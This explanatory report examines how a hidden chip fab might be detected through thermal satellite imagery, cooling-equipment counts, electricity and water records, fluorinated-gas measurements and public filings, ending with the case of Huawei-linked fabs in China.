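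Older civilian satellites such as Landsat, whose thermal pixels are 100 metres wide, are too coarse to detect the small plant. The plant would need four mid-sized cooling-tower units, each removing about 4 MW of heat, plus spares. If each unit has a 50-square-metre opening and releases air 12 degrees warmer than the surroundings, the four openings would fill 2 percent of one pixel and raise its average temperature by about a quarter of a degree. Landsat's sensors can register a change that small, but the temperatures of neighbouring roofs, roads and fields differ by several degrees, which would hide it. The large plant would need about 36 units, which would raise a pixel's average temperature by about 2 degrees if they all sat within it. That might show in a series of night images. These are rough estimates that would change with wind, humidity and season.

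Stanford HAI's *Thermal Satellite Imagery for the Detection and Monitoring of Nuclear Weapons* (2024) describes HotSat-1, which the British company Satellite Vu launched in 2023, as the first commercial high-resolution thermal satellite. Its pixels were about 3.5 metres wide, so each cooling-tower unit would have covered about four pixels and appeared as a distinct warm spot. Analysts and students at Stanford used thermal images alongside ordinary ones and concluded that a dormant North Korean reactor was probably running again.

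The Stanford team already knew where the reactor was and only had to find out whether it was working. Searching a whole country for an unknown plant is much harder. Stanford HAI estimates that one analyst can review only about 100 square kilometres of high-resolution imagery a day. At that rate, one pass over China would take 96,000 working days, or about 400 analysts for a year. They would find many warm buildings, because hospitals, food factories and shopping centres have cooling towers too. A thermal image is most useful after other evidence has raised suspicion about a site, when it can show, for example, that a supposed warehouse stays hot all night.

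The owner could also make the heat less visible by pumping it into a large body of water, an option Wasil and colleagues mention. To limit the water's temperature rise to 3 degrees, the small plant would need about one cubic metre of river water a second and the large one about eleven. A big river would hardly change in either case, although a sharp thermal image might show a warm patch at the outlet.

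### Estimating power from cooling equipment

Epoch AI, which estimated the power of Colossus by counting its cooling equipment, has applied the same method to a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. For *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) bought high-resolution images, identified the type and size of each cooling unit, and estimated how much heat the units could remove. From that they calculated that the computers in four buildings could draw 286 MW.

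All three zones of the campus contain nearly identical three-storey buildings, but those in the northern zone have far fewer cooling towers, so Cottier and Bye concluded that the northern buildings probably do not hold powerful AI chips. They also looked for signs that the equipment was running. One image shows what appears to be water vapour above a tower. In another, the fans have coloured "ghosts" because the satellite records each colour at a slightly different moment and the blades moved in between.

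Counting cooling units would work on a fab too, since its electricity also becomes heat, but the result would be less precise. A fab's chillers remove moisture from the outside air as well as heat from the machines, so in a humid climate the cooling equipment has to be bigger than the electricity use suggests. Some of the heat also leaves in the exhaust air instead of through a cooling tower. At both kinds of site, spare units make the count less reliable because an analyst cannot tell an idle spare from a working unit.

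Converting power into output adds a larger uncertainty. Even if a fab were known to draw exactly 143 MW, it could be making 75,000 wafers a month at 40 layers or 38,000 at 80. Epoch has a milder version of this problem because it must estimate which chips are in the building. It estimates that Horinger has the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000.

Cottier and Bye also started with much information that nobody would have about a secret plant. They knew that the campus belonged to Huawei, and Huawei's documents describe the type of servers it uses. Their method measures a site that someone has already found. It could still help identify a secret fab by showing that a building labeled as something else has as much rooftop cooling as a fab.

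### Power lines, grid records and generators

Outsiders can also look at how a site gets its electricity. The Federation of American Scientists explains that a substation, which lowers the voltage for a site, has transformers that show up in sharp images, while a switchyard, which only routes power, generally has none. The cables from a substation may run underground. Where the transformers are visible, their size sets a rough upper limit on the load. The large plant would normally need its own high-voltage connection, while the small one could share a substation with the rest of an industrial estate.

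Grid records would be more informative than images if an outsider could get them. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* suggests obtaining the utility's data through espionage or placing measuring devices on the grid. The most useful record would be the hourly load at a single substation. The planned Kaohsiung fab would have a peak demand of 210 MW and an average of 205 MW, so its load would hardly vary between day and night. By comparison, the average load across Taiwan in December 2025 was 27,037 MW, or 86 percent of the 31,441 MW peak, according to Taipower's monthly summary, *簡明月報*.

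Looking for a flat electricity load would rule out factories that work one or two shifts or close on Sundays. In China the best time to look would be the Lunar New Year, when many factories shut for a week or more and a fab would keep running. Data centres, aluminium smelters, chemical works and display factories would also keep running, so they would remain on the analyst's much shorter list.

National electricity statistics are far too coarse to reveal a single secret fab. Taipower's *電力使用量按行業別分* breaks down 167 billion kWh of Taiwanese consumption in 2025 by industry. The small plant's 125 million kWh a year would be less than 0.1 percent of that, and the large plant's use would be less than 1 percent. China's grid is about forty times as large as Taiwan's, so even the large plant would add only about 0.01 percent to China's consumption. Wasil and colleagues note that economists have compared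 electricity use with reported growth to see whether China exaggerates its economic output, but those comparisons looked for discrepancies across a whole economy. A government could also leave the plant out of the statistics it publishes.

Generating power on site would keep the plant's electricity use out of the utility's records, but the plant would need a supply of fuel. If the generators were 40 percent efficient, the small plant would burn about 86,000 cubic metres of natural gas a day, or about 86,000 litres of diesel, which would take three road tankers a day to deliver. The large plant would need ten times as much fuel, which in practice means a gas pipeline or a coal supply. Generation would also raise the heat leaving the small site from 14 MW to about 36 MW, part of it as hot exhaust from stacks that are easy to see in a thermal image.

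Solar panels are a poor power source for a plant that runs all night. TSMC's panels produced about 25 GWh in 2025, less than 0.1% of the electricity the company used. The small plant would need five times as much as those panels produced.

A cheat could hide the plant better by putting it next to a power station, an evasion that Wasil and colleagues list for data centres. A large coal station uses roughly 5 to 8 percent of its output to run its own pumps, fans and mills, which is 50 to 80 MW for a 1,000 MW station. The small plant's 14 MW could pass as part of that consumption, and its heat would be about 1 percent of what the station already gives off. The large plant would take 14 percent of the station's output, and grid operators would notice the missing power.

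### Water mains and wastewater

Satellites cannot measure the flow in a buried pipe, so monitoring a fab's water requires the water company's records or samples of the plant's wastewater. The volume of wastewater would be of little use without a meter on the sewer, but its chemistry is more distinctive. TSMC monitors ten pollutants, including fluoride, ammonia, copper and cobalt. Fluoride comes mostly from the acid and gases that etch silicon and its oxides, and copper from the wiring in the chips.

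An investigator would need to sample the water close to the outlet, before a river diluted it. A fab that treats its waste well removes most of these substances before discharge. In many industrial districts, the wastewater goes to a treatment works shared by dozens of factories, including display plants and circuit-board makers that discharge the same chemicals. A sample from the plant's own drain could be strong evidence, but an investigator would have to get to the edge of the site to collect it.

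### Do utilities give a fab away?

The small plant's electricity use would not make it easy to find. It draws 14 MW, and a search for unexplained loads of that size would return far too many candidates. That is about 300 times what Taipower's average customer on a business tariff uses, but the average includes thousands of workshops. A cement works making a little over a million tonnes a year draws about as much, and also runs day and night. The chip designer MediaTek opened a data centre in Taiwan whose first phase alone provides 15 MW, according to Taipei Times (2026). China has a great many sites of that size.

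The electricity argument is much stronger for the large plant. A load of 143 MW is half the computing capacity that Cottier and Bye found at Horinger, or roughly the demand of a smelter making 90,000 tonnes of aluminium a year. Such a plant needs its own high-voltage line, dozens of cooling-tower units and as much water as a town, and an intelligence agency with good images would not overlook all of these for long. Officials also have to plan for such loads before construction. When Taiwan reviewed the environmental effects of a 3-nanometre fab in Tainan in 2018, a committee member doubted that the island had enough water and power for it. Ling Yu-han (凌郁涵) reports for the financial news site Anue that the water agency, the energy bureau and Taipower all had to guarantee the supply before the project could pass the review.

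A closed state would hold no such public review, but its planners would still have to find the power, and the equipment would still stand in the open. The owner of the large plant could hide its purpose, but would need a cover story that explains the electricity, the water and the flat load together. A warehouse or an ordinary assembly plant would not explain them, and a data centre would explain the power but not the wastewater. A display factory would explain nearly everything, as would a new building on the site of a legal fab, where the extra load would look like an ordinary expansion.

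## Fluorinated gases from chipmaking in the air over East Asia

A working fab also emits small amounts of fluorinated gas through its exhaust stacks. Atmospheric chemists track these gases because, per kilogram, they warm the climate thousands of times more than carbon dioxide does. Several stations in East Asia can measure them. These measurements could in principle reveal an undeclared fab, but whether they would depends mostly on how much gas the fab emits and how far away the instruments are.

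### What fabs release

Fabs use CF4 mostly for etching, and C2F6 and NF3 mostly for cleaning the chambers used to deposit thin films. An electrical discharge breaks the gas into reactive fluorine, which combines with leftover silicon and carries it off to the pumps. Arnold, Manning and colleagues explain in *Inverse modelling of CF4 and NF3 emissions in East Asia* (2018) that chipmakers began adopting NF3 in the late 1990s because a far larger share of it turns into useful fluorine than is the case with C2F6.

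The amount of gas that gets past abatement equipment varies from fab to fab. According to Arnold and colleagues, it depends on the product, on recipes that companies keep secret, and on how well the equipment works outside tests. In the preprint *Global distribution of tetrafluoromethane (CF4) and hexafluoroethane (C2F6) emissions*, Püschel, Vojta and colleagues (2025) say only that significant fractions still escape. Industry figures are a poor guide, since the best industry-based estimate of global NF3 emissions was about 35 percent of the emissions researchers calculated from air measurements.

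It is safer to estimate a plant's emissions by working backwards from atmospheric measurements. Püschel and colleagues attribute 81 percent of the world's CF4 emissions to aluminium smelting. If electronics factories released all the rest, they emitted about 2,900 tonnes a year in 2018–2023, when the world's fabs could process very roughly 10 million 300-millimetre wafers a month. That is about 24 grams per wafer. The same calculation for South Korea in 2015 gives about 19 grams. The small plant would therefore emit some 1.5 tonnes of CF4 a year and the large plant 15. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two, because it attributes emissions from display and solar factories to chips, while advanced wafers need more etching than average. South Korea's NF3 emissions suggest that the small plant would also emit about 2 tonnes of that gas a year.

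Aluminium smelters are the main competing source of CF4. When too little alumina is dissolved in a smelting cell, the voltage jumps and the cell emits CF4 with a little C2F6. Rare-earth smelters emit these gases in a similar way. Smelting does not emit NF3, but display and solar-panel factories use it, as fabs do. NF3 has no known natural source, which is why *Fully fluorinated non-carbon compounds NF3 and SF6 as ideal technosignature gases* (2023) proposes it as a sign of industry on other planets. Air stored before 1975 contains no detectable NF3.

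### From air samples to emission maps

South Korea's Gosan station is on a 72-metre cliff on the island of Jeju. The Korean mainland is 100 kilometres away and Shanghai 500, so over a year the wind brings air from most of the region's industry. Every 130 minutes an instrument called Medusa takes in air, concentrates the trace gases, separates them in a gas chromatograph and identifies them by the mass of their fragments. It measures a reference gas before and after each sample to correct for drift. In 2018 only about 20 Medusas were running worldwide, and nobody had shown that any other instrument could measure NF3 in ordinary air.

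The readings consist of a slowly rising background with spikes when polluted air arrives. Researchers use inverse modelling to find out where a spike came from. They release thousands of imaginary particles at the station in a weather model and run the winds backwards, usually for 30 days. Wherever many particles pass close to the ground, an emission would have raised the reading. Repeating this for every sample gives a table, H, of how much each grid square would add to each reading for a given rate of emission.

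The researchers then look for the emissions, x, whose predicted readings, Hx, best match the real ones, y. There are usually too many squares for the data to settle, so they start from a prior estimate, x_p, and minimise

J(x) = ½(x − x_p)ᵀB⁻¹(x − x_p) + ½(Hx − y)ᵀR⁻¹(Hx − y)

The first term grows as the answer moves away from the prior estimate, and the second grows as the predictions differ more from the readings. B represents the uncertainty in the prior estimate, and R the uncertainty in the readings and the wind model. If R is large compared with the signal, the answer stays close to the prior estimate.

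An, Prinn and colleagues (2024), in *Substantial increase in perfluorocarbons CF4 (PFC-14) and C2F6 (PFC-116) emissions in China*, distributed their prior estimate of emissions according to the brightness of lights at night, then scaled it up or down one region at a time. This method would attribute most of the gas from a secret fab in an unlit valley to the brightest towns in the same region.

### Estimates for East Asia

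Arnold and colleagues used only Gosan to locate emissions, with a station in Ireland supplying the starting estimate of the background. Because South Korea is so close to Gosan, they could estimate its 2015 NF3 emissions fairly precisely, at 600 ± 70 tonnes. Their estimate of China's CF4 emissions was less certain, at 4,300 ± 2,700 tonnes. For 2012, they estimated that China emitted 8,250 tonnes of CF4, or 74 percent of the world's emissions, but they thought this result was very likely spurious. An and colleagues, who had nine stations inside China, later estimated 4,700 tonnes for that year.

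Some of the South Korean hotspots appeared year after year, which suggests that they were real. But one NF3 hotspot, near Ulsan, coincides with a factory that makes the gas, so it might have misled an investigator looking for a fab. For Taiwan, already one of the world's largest chip producers, measurements at Gosan could show only that CF4 emissions were probably below 500 tonnes. None of the estimates for North Korea exceeded 100 tonnes, but six plants as big as the large one could operate without exceeding that limit.

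Using their nine stations, An and colleagues found that China's CF4 emissions rose from 4,700 tonnes in 2012 to 8,300 in 2021, and its C2F6 emissions from 740 tonnes in 2011 to 1,320 in 2021. Weng, An and colleagues (2024), in *Nitrogen Trifluoride Emissions in China from 2017 to 2021*, found high NF3 emissions around the Pearl and Yangtze river deltas and in Hubei, where China has many chip factories, but also in Hebei, Henan and Shandong. Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Modeling of High Global Warming Potential Perfluorinated Greenhouse Gases*, used a station at Shenzhen and found that NF3 emissions in south-eastern China were growing by about 40 percent a year. Püschel and colleagues made the newest of these estimates, using 52 stations around the world.

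| Study | Gases and years | Finest resolution | China's emissions, tonnes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arnold and colleagues | CF4 2008–2015, NF3 2014–2015 | About 3,300 km² | CF4: 4,300 ± 2,700 (2015) |
| An and colleagues | CF4 and C2F6, 2011–2021 | 150 regions across Asia and the western Pacific | CF4: 7,700–8,900; C2F6: 1,240–1,400 (2021) |
| Weng and colleagues | NF3, 2017–2021 | Provinces and river deltas | NF3: 1,280–1,550 (2021) |
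| Püschel and colleagues | CF4 and C2F6, 2006–2023 | One degree, about 10,000 km² | CF4: 8,300 ± 800; C2F6: 1,460 ± 190 (2018–2023 average) |

These areas are the size of the model's grid squares, and the data often cannot support that much detail, so Arnold and colleagues warn against reading too much into their Chinese hotspots.

The ratio of C2F6 to CF4 helps to distinguish emissions from aluminium smelters and electronics factories. By weight, it is about 0.1 for smelters and about 0.4 for electronics. An and colleagues found ratios near 0.1 in western China, which has many smelters, and an average of 0.28 in the east. If the two industries were the only sources, electronics would account for (0.28 − 0.1) / (0.4 − 0.1), or 60 percent, of CF4 in the east. However, the electronics ratio has an uncertainty of 0.19, and at 0.59 the share would be only 37 percent. The ratio also doesn't distinguish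 fabs from display factories, which are the hardest buildings to tell apart from fabs in satellite images.

National totals are not precise enough to reveal a single plant. The uncertainty in China's CF4 emissions is about 600 tonnes either way, 40 times what the large plant would emit. Püschel and colleagues, like two earlier teams, found that China's CF4 emissions fell by about a fifth in 2019, roughly the emissions of a hundred large plants. Nobody has a good explanation for the drop, and Püschel and colleagues cannot rule out that their method produced part of it.

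A treaty body might instead add up the emissions that declared factories report and look for an excess in the air. At present that would mostly uncover legal factories with poor emissions records, because China's official reports cover only 34 to 41 percent of the CF4 and 23 to 28 percent of the C2F6 that An and colleagues measured.

China's meteorological administration runs the nine stations that An and colleagues relied on, so a Chinese government trying to hide a chip factory would control the best-placed instruments. In the station list that Püschel published with the preprint, data from Shangdianzi, the Chinese station with the most frequent readings, end in December 2021, and data from Gosan end in December 2019. With fewer readings from the region, the estimates for China in 2022 and 2023 are much less certain.

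### How researchers traced CFC-11

The best test of the method involved CFC-11, a gas once widely used in refrigerators and insulating foam. The Montreal Protocol bans its production because it destroys the ozone layer. Emissions began to rise unexpectedly in 2013, but scientists did not report the problem until 2018, after noticing that the global concentration was falling more slowly than expected. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, May 2019) identified the region responsible.

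Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China* gives the researchers' own account. Readings at Gosan and at Hateruma, a Japanese island near Taiwan, pointed to a growing source nearby. Wind models placed most of the increase in and around Shandong and Hebei, two provinces that together are nearly as large as Germany. Emissions from the region were around 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than before.

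People on the ground found the users of CFC-11 before Rigby and colleagues had published the location of the emissions. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, sent investigators to China straight after the 2018 report, and they found widespread illegal use by makers of insulating foam, according to its *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China*. The researchers wrote in The Conversation (2019) that Chinese authorities had closed some illegal production sites, and that gaps in the monitoring network had slowed the search. By 2019 emissions from eastern China had returned to their earlier level of several thousand tonnes a year, according to *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals* (2021).

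It took about five years to notice the violation and six to trace it to a group of provinces. A hidden fab would be much harder to find. The CFC-11 increase weighed nearly 500 times as much as the CF4 that the large plant would emit in a year. Any new production of CFC-11 was also illegal, whereas smelters and declared fabs would still emit thousands of tonnes of CF4.

A similar case involves HFC-23, which is mainly a by-product of making one refrigerant at well-known factories. Inside Climate News' *Is China Emitting a Climate Super Pollutant* reports that researchers traced 94 percent of East Asia's HFC-23 emissions in 2019 to eastern China, but that the source of more recent high readings at the same station is unknown.

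More stations would help locate emissions, though perhaps not precisely enough to find one factory. *Characterization of German SF6 Emissions* draws on 22 European sites to study SF6, a gas used mainly in electrical switchgear. Years of European data had already shown large emissions in southern Germany, which is still a wide area to search.

### The plume from one fab

A fab that loses 10 tonnes of CF4 a year emits 0.32 grams a second. Ten kilometres downwind, on a sunny day with a wind of 5 metres a second, the plume might be 2 kilometres wide and 1 kilometre deep. Each second's gas would then mix into 2,000 × 1,000 × 5 = 10 million cubic metres of air, giving 32 billionths of a gram per cubic metre, or about 9 parts per trillion. On a still night the gas would stay in a shallower layer and the concentration would be higher. After crossing the sea to Gosan, the plume might be 100 kilometres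 wide. It would then have mixed into 50 times as much air and would add less than 0.2 parts per trillion.

| | CF4 lost per year | Added 10 km downwind | Added when the plume is 100 km wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small plant | 1.5 tonnes | 1.3 parts per trillion | 0.03 parts per trillion |
| Example above | 10 tonnes | 9 parts per trillion | 0.18 parts per trillion |
| Large plant | 15 tonnes | 13 parts per trillion | 0.26 parts per trillion |

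The background concentration is about 90 parts per trillion, and a continuously running Medusa instrument measures it to within about 0.15 percent, or 0.14 parts per trillion. At 10 kilometres, even the small plant would raise the concentration by roughly ten times that margin. In the wide plume, the large plant would raise it by about twice the margin and the small plant by a fifth of it.

At long range, the main limit is error in the wind model, which is much larger than the instrument's error. Püschel and colleagues allow 2 parts per trillion for wind-model error, a figure they call arbitrary. If the errors in each reading were independent, averaging about 500 readings taken with the plume overhead would reduce the error to a third of the large plant's signal. Gosan takes about 4,000 readings a year, so if the wind blew from the right direction a tenth of the time, collecting them would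 take a little over a year. The small plant would need about 50,000 readings, which would take more than a century. Even the estimate for the large plant is optimistic, because real errors tend to repeat from one day to the next and other factories upwind change their output.

NF3 gives a clearer signal close to the source because its background concentration is only a few parts per trillion. The small plant's 2 tonnes a year would add about 2 parts per trillion at 10 kilometres, raising the concentration by perhaps half.

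### Satellites, sampling near the site and better abatement

Satellites can measure CF4, but not in a way that would help find a secret plant. The Canadian satellite SCISAT detects it from sunlight passing through the edge of the atmosphere. This method averages the gas over hundreds of kilometres and mostly misses the lowest layer, where a plume would be. A satellite looking straight down would measure the plume together with all the CF4 above it. In the 10-tonne example, the plume would add about 1 percent to that column in a strip 2 kilometres wide, and the small plant's plume would add less than 0.2 percent. No satellite now in orbit appears able to measure CF4 that precisely over such a small area.

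Sampling near the site is far more promising. One kilometre downwind, the plume might be 300 metres wide and 100 metres deep. The small plant would then add nearly 90 parts per trillion of CF4, doubling the background, and raise NF3 to dozens of times its normal level. The sampler could fill flasks and send them away for analysis instead of bringing a Medusa to the site. Most of the Chinese stations do this, and the Beijing laboratory that receives their flasks measures CF4 to within 1 percent. A single flask filled just downwind of the fence could show that a supposed data centre or medicine factory was using chipmaking gases, although it could not rule out a display or solar plant.

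But someone has to know where to collect the flask sample. Keeping every part of China within 10 kilometres of a monitoring station would take about 48,000 stations, and each would detect a fab only when the wind blew from the fab toward it. Inspectors with a van could cover the industrial districts much more cheaply if a treaty let them drive freely.

Better abatement would defeat distant monitoring more easily than it would defeat sampling near the plant. If the owner of the small plant cut its remaining emissions by 90%, the CF4 signal at 10 kilometres would fall to about the precision of the best instruments. At one kilometre it would still be about 9 parts per trillion, ten times the precision of a flask measurement. The owner could also clean the chambers with pure fluorine, which reacts quickly and leaves no long-lived gas, but the plant would still emit etching gases.

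Legal fabs and display factories next door would mask the plant's gases at either distance.

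## The Huawei-linked fabs in China

Since 2020, journalists, industry analysts and American officials have tried to work out whether Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, secretly controls a group of chip plants that carry other companies' names. They have used satellite images, company records, purchase data and informants. This is the closest there has been to a public search for hidden fabs, although the plants stand in plain view in large cities and the investigators are looking for evidence that Huawei controls them.

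In 2019 the United States put Huawei on the Entity List. American suppliers now need a licence to sell to it, and officials often refuse to grant one. Officials add companies to the list by name, so a plant under an unlisted name could buy machines that Huawei could not. Huawei therefore had a strong reason to hide its role in a plant, but little reason to hide the building.

### How the reports built up

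An early report in the Los Angeles Times (2020) described plans for a Huawei plant that would start with 45-nanometre chips and reach 20 nanometres by late 2022, citing engineers and executives who knew the project. The companies that later came under suspicion announced themselves openly. SwaySure, a memory-chip maker, began in March 2022 with 5 billion yuan (about $745 million) of registered capital, all controlled by Shenzhen's city government. EqualOcean, which took those details from Chinese state media, also reported that the company had hired Yukio Sakamoto, a former president of the Japanese memory maker Elpida. The same year, American officials put another Shenzhen chip company, PXW, on the Entity List.

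The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, made the wider allegation in an unpublished presentation to its members. The presentation reached Bloomberg, according to *Huawei accused of using affiliates to skirt US chip sanctions* (2023). TRT World reports that the association claimed Huawei had bought at least two existing plants, was building three more under other companies' names, and was receiving about $30 billion from the state. Neither Huawei nor the association had responded to the story when TechNode's *SIA raises concerns over Huawei's expanding chip facility networks in China* (2023) appeared. The association's members compete with Chinese chipmakers and share suppliers with them, so they were well placed to hear about new plants but also had an interest in raising the alarm.

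Weeks later, the analysis firm TechInsights took apart the processor in a new Huawei phone and concluded that SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, had made it with a 7-nanometre process, according to IET's *New Huawei smartphone includes advanced China-made chip, surprising analysts*. *U.S. chipmaking gear helped make the advanced processor* (Koc and Hawkins, 2024) later reported, citing people familiar with the production, that SMIC and Huawei had relied on American technology. The teardown identified the chip's maker and node, which no satellite image could have done. But SMIC was already well known, so the teardown revealed nothing about the plants in the association's warning.

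Bloomberg next traced the funding. After the 2019 listing, the authorities set up an investment fund, the Shenzhen Major Industry Investment Group, to build a supply chain for Huawei, according to TrendForce's *Chinese Government Invests in Huawei Supply Chain* (2023). In October 2024 the leaders of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) asked the Commerce Department to act against what they called Huawei's "clandestine network". They wanted restrictions on SwaySure, Pengxinxu and SiEn, a chipmaker in Qingdao, according to Export Compliance Daily (2024), but wrote only that the network "appears to include" these firms.

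Twelve days after the letter, the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis published a more detailed account, *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024). It included a partial family tree of Huawei's alleged companies and used satellite images to show where their plants stood. Pengjin, which could import most foreign machines, was building a cleanroom across the street from PXW, which could not. Another unlisted company, Pensun, had a plant next to one of SMIC's. Two other SMIC fabs were connected by an enclosed overhead track that could carry wafers between them, although only one was on the Entity List.

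Patel and colleagues claimed to have found these pairs "with some satellite photos in trivial time", but they already had the companies' names, and identifying the companies is most of the work. The images show only that two buildings are close together. Nobody has published evidence that machines or wafers crossed between them, though Patel and colleagues plainly think it would be naive to assume that none did.

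### The American listing in December 2024

In December 2024 the United States restricted SwaySure, Pengxinxu, SiEn and seven other companies, most of them suppliers of equipment or materials, over their connection with Huawei. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024) that they "pose a significant risk of contributing to the efforts of Huawei" to make advanced chips in China. The bureau needs only reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that such a risk exists, and a committee of officials can add a company by majority vote. The bureau did not publish the facts behind these listings.

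The notice covers a risk that the companies would help Huawei. An independent supplier could pose that risk too, so the listing does not prove ownership, though several later articles treat it as proof. One of them, TechRadar's *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust?* (July 2026), argues that American investigators must have concluded that the companies operate as a single network. They may have, but the listing did not require that conclusion.

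The listing still let SwaySure and Pengxinxu apply for case-by-case approval to buy less sensitive equipment, while SiEn faced a general presumption of refusal. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar Urges Raimondo to Close Dangerous Loopholes in New Export Control Rules* reports that the committee's chairman objected to these exceptions and to continued sales to listed fabs connected by bridges or tunnels to unlisted ones. Pengjin was not among the ten companies.

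In November 2026, the United States blacklisted Megaspeed, a buyer of Nvidia processors, and six affiliates over the suspected diversion of AI chips to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*. This is the newest American listing, and it does not concern fabs.

### Three buildings in Guanlan

The Financial Times published the most concrete evidence in May 2025. Its reporters spoke to several people who knew about the plants, visited the area and obtained satellite images of three sites in Guanlan, a district of Huawei's home city, Shenzhen. OODA Loop's *Satellite images reveal Huawei's advanced chip production line in China* summarises their conclusion that Huawei was the main force behind all three. The sources said that Huawei operated one plant itself and would make 7-nanometre phone processors and Ascend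 AI chips there. SwaySure ran the second, and SiCarrier, which makes chipmaking equipment, ran the third.

The images came from the satellite company Planet Labs and dated from 2022 and April 2025, according to heise's *Huawei is now apparently also a chip manufacturer*. A commercial satellite had therefore recorded the site at the start of construction, three years before a newspaper explained what was being built there. The archive had not led anyone to publish the address, but once the reporters knew it, they could look back through the earlier images.

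The three plants share a distinctive architectural style, which the newspaper treated as a sign of common control. That inference is reasonable, but the city's fund backed the whole group, and a single public investor might well use one architect and one builder. The Asia Business Daily's *Building an 'AI Supply Chain' in Shenzhen with Equipment, Design, and Production* reports that two of the plants formally belong to SiCarrier and SwaySure. Huawei denied having ties to the two start-ups, while industry experts said it supported them with investment, staff and technology, according to TecnoAndroid's *Huawei costruisce fabbriche segrete di chip per combattere le sanzioni statunitensi*.

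Accounts conflict on whether the third plant, which Huawei reportedly ran itself, was working. heise reported that Huawei had put it into operation. TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Builds 7nm AI Chip Line* (2025), drawing on the same Financial Times story, describes construction as nearly finished and full operation as at least a year away, because Huawei planned to rely on untested Chinese machines. TrendForce's version fits better with the Financial Times's description of a line that Huawei "is building". Both outlets had the same photographs to go on, which suggests that the images did not settle the question.

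### The claim of eleven fabs

The figure of 11 Huawei fabs first appeared in the same month, in the South Korean trade publication The Elec. Tsai and Li relay its claim in *Huawei's quiet IDM ambition* that Huawei controls seven chip companies, which together operate 11 fabs, or possibly 20 sites including research centres. City governments own most of the companies. None acknowledges a link to Huawei, but an industry insider told Korean media that everybody in the business considers them Huawei's, and that even employees talk about it.

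The total does not match the counts for individual companies. Tsai and Li give SiEn five fabs and PXW and Pensun two each, and report that The Elec counted three for SwaySure from satellite images. That makes 12 fabs for only four of the seven companies, though some of these "fabs" may be separate buildings of one plant. The Elec's sources also thought that the Guanlan plant the Financial Times had attributed to Huawei was probably SwaySure's.

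The Elec also reported that at least five of the fabs could make chips below 7 nanometres, which is hard to believe. SMIC, with far more experience, was selling 7-nanometre-class chips, and no Chinese fab is known to have the EUV machines that chipmakers normally use below that level. One of the five companies, SwaySure, makes memory chips, and node labels mean something different for memory than for logic.

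The figure of 11 fabs reappeared in July 2026 alongside a new claim about a memory plant. tbreak traces the figure to The Elec's 2025 report, so its reappearance was not a second confirmation. According to *China's Memory Manufacturing Push*, industry analysts claimed that SwaySure, Huawei and the city of Shenzhen were building a memory plant with a planned capacity of 140,000 wafer starts a month, almost three times that of the large hypothetical plant. At the lowest electricity use per wafer considered earlier for TSMC, it would draw about 270 MW, so satellites and utility records could confirm or refute the claim once such a plant was running. Huawei denies the claim, and an article quoted in Slashdot's *Is Huawei Building Its Own DRAM Fab?* notes that no one has independently confirmed the plan and that many of the technical details come from a single account on X.

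Many of the reports also rely on one another. According to the South China Morning Post, the lawmakers' 2024 letter relied on Bloomberg's reporting, and so did much of what came after it. SemiAnalysis drew on Bloomberg and the letter, and its founder, Dylan Patel, then appeared as an expert in the Financial Times story. The association's $30 billion was an estimated total in 2023 but became "last year's" funding in the SemiAnalysis account. The dozen or so reports rest on perhaps four or five separate bodies of evidence: Bloomberg's sources, the Financial Times's sources and visits, The Elec's contacts, the SemiAnalysis images and spending data, and whatever the American government knows.

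| Company or plant | Formal owner | Reported products | What remains in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| PXW (Pengxinwei), Shenzhen | City investment fund | Older logic chips in some accounts, advanced ones in others | Node, output, Huawei's role |
| Pengxinxu, apparently now Pensun, Shenzhen | City investment fund | Older logic chips or phone processors | Node, output, Huawei's role |
| SwaySure, Shenzhen | City investment fund | Memory | Number of plants, output, Huawei's role |
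| Pengjin, Shenzhen | City investment fund | Power chips | Whether its neighbour PXW uses its machines |
| SiEn, Qingdao | City government | Power chips or chips for connected devices | Node, Huawei's role |
| DGGMT, Dongguan | City government | Phone chips | Almost everything |
| Fujian Jinhua | State-backed | Memory | Huawei's role |
| Third Guanlan plant, Shenzhen | None reported | 7-nanometre processors, planned | Who runs it, whether it produces anything |

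In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) believe that Huawei owns and runs its own fabs, but report that SMIC still made all of Huawei's high-volume chips in September 2025. A year later, Huawei was testing a Chinese-built lithography machine on its own production lines, according to The Next Web's *China's answer to ASML runs on Zeiss lenses, Financial Times reports*. Huawei therefore seems to have some production lines, though nobody outside the company has shown what they make or how much.

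### Finding a fab in public records

Building a fab in China normally leaves records in many offices, and outsiders can read a surprising number of them. A company registry shows a firm's owners, capital, managers and past names. Different reports call what seems to be the same Shenzhen company Pengxinxu, Pengxinshu, PXX, PST and Pensun, so someone searching for only one name would miss reports that use the others.

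Company registries correctly trace legal ownership of the Shenzhen firms to the city's investment fund. But one company can control another without owning a share of it, by lending it staff, designing its production process or promising to buy everything it makes. Nearly all the evidence that Huawei does these things has come from human sources.

Environmental filings can reveal a lot about a plant's size. Chinese law requires builders to assess a project's environmental effects and publish the result, unless the state requires secrecy. A fab's filing usually gives the planned number of wafers, since estimates of wastewater and gas emissions are based on it, and often lists the chemicals and main machines. State-owned buyers generally have to advertise large purchases and announce the winning bidder, again with an exemption for secrets, so an analyst can sometimes count a fab's etching machines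 from its tender notices. Land offices publish the buyer, area and permitted use of industrial plots. Job advertisements often mention the process or machine model that an applicant should know.

| Record | What it can show about a fab | Could China shut it off? |
|---|---|---|
| Company registry | Owners, capital, managers, old names | Yes |
| Environmental filing | Planned output, chemicals, sometimes machines | Yes |
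| Tender notice | Machines bought, contractors, dates | Yes |
| Land record | Site, area, buyer, date of sale | Yes |
| Job advertisement | Process, equipment, location | Mostly, by recruiting privately |
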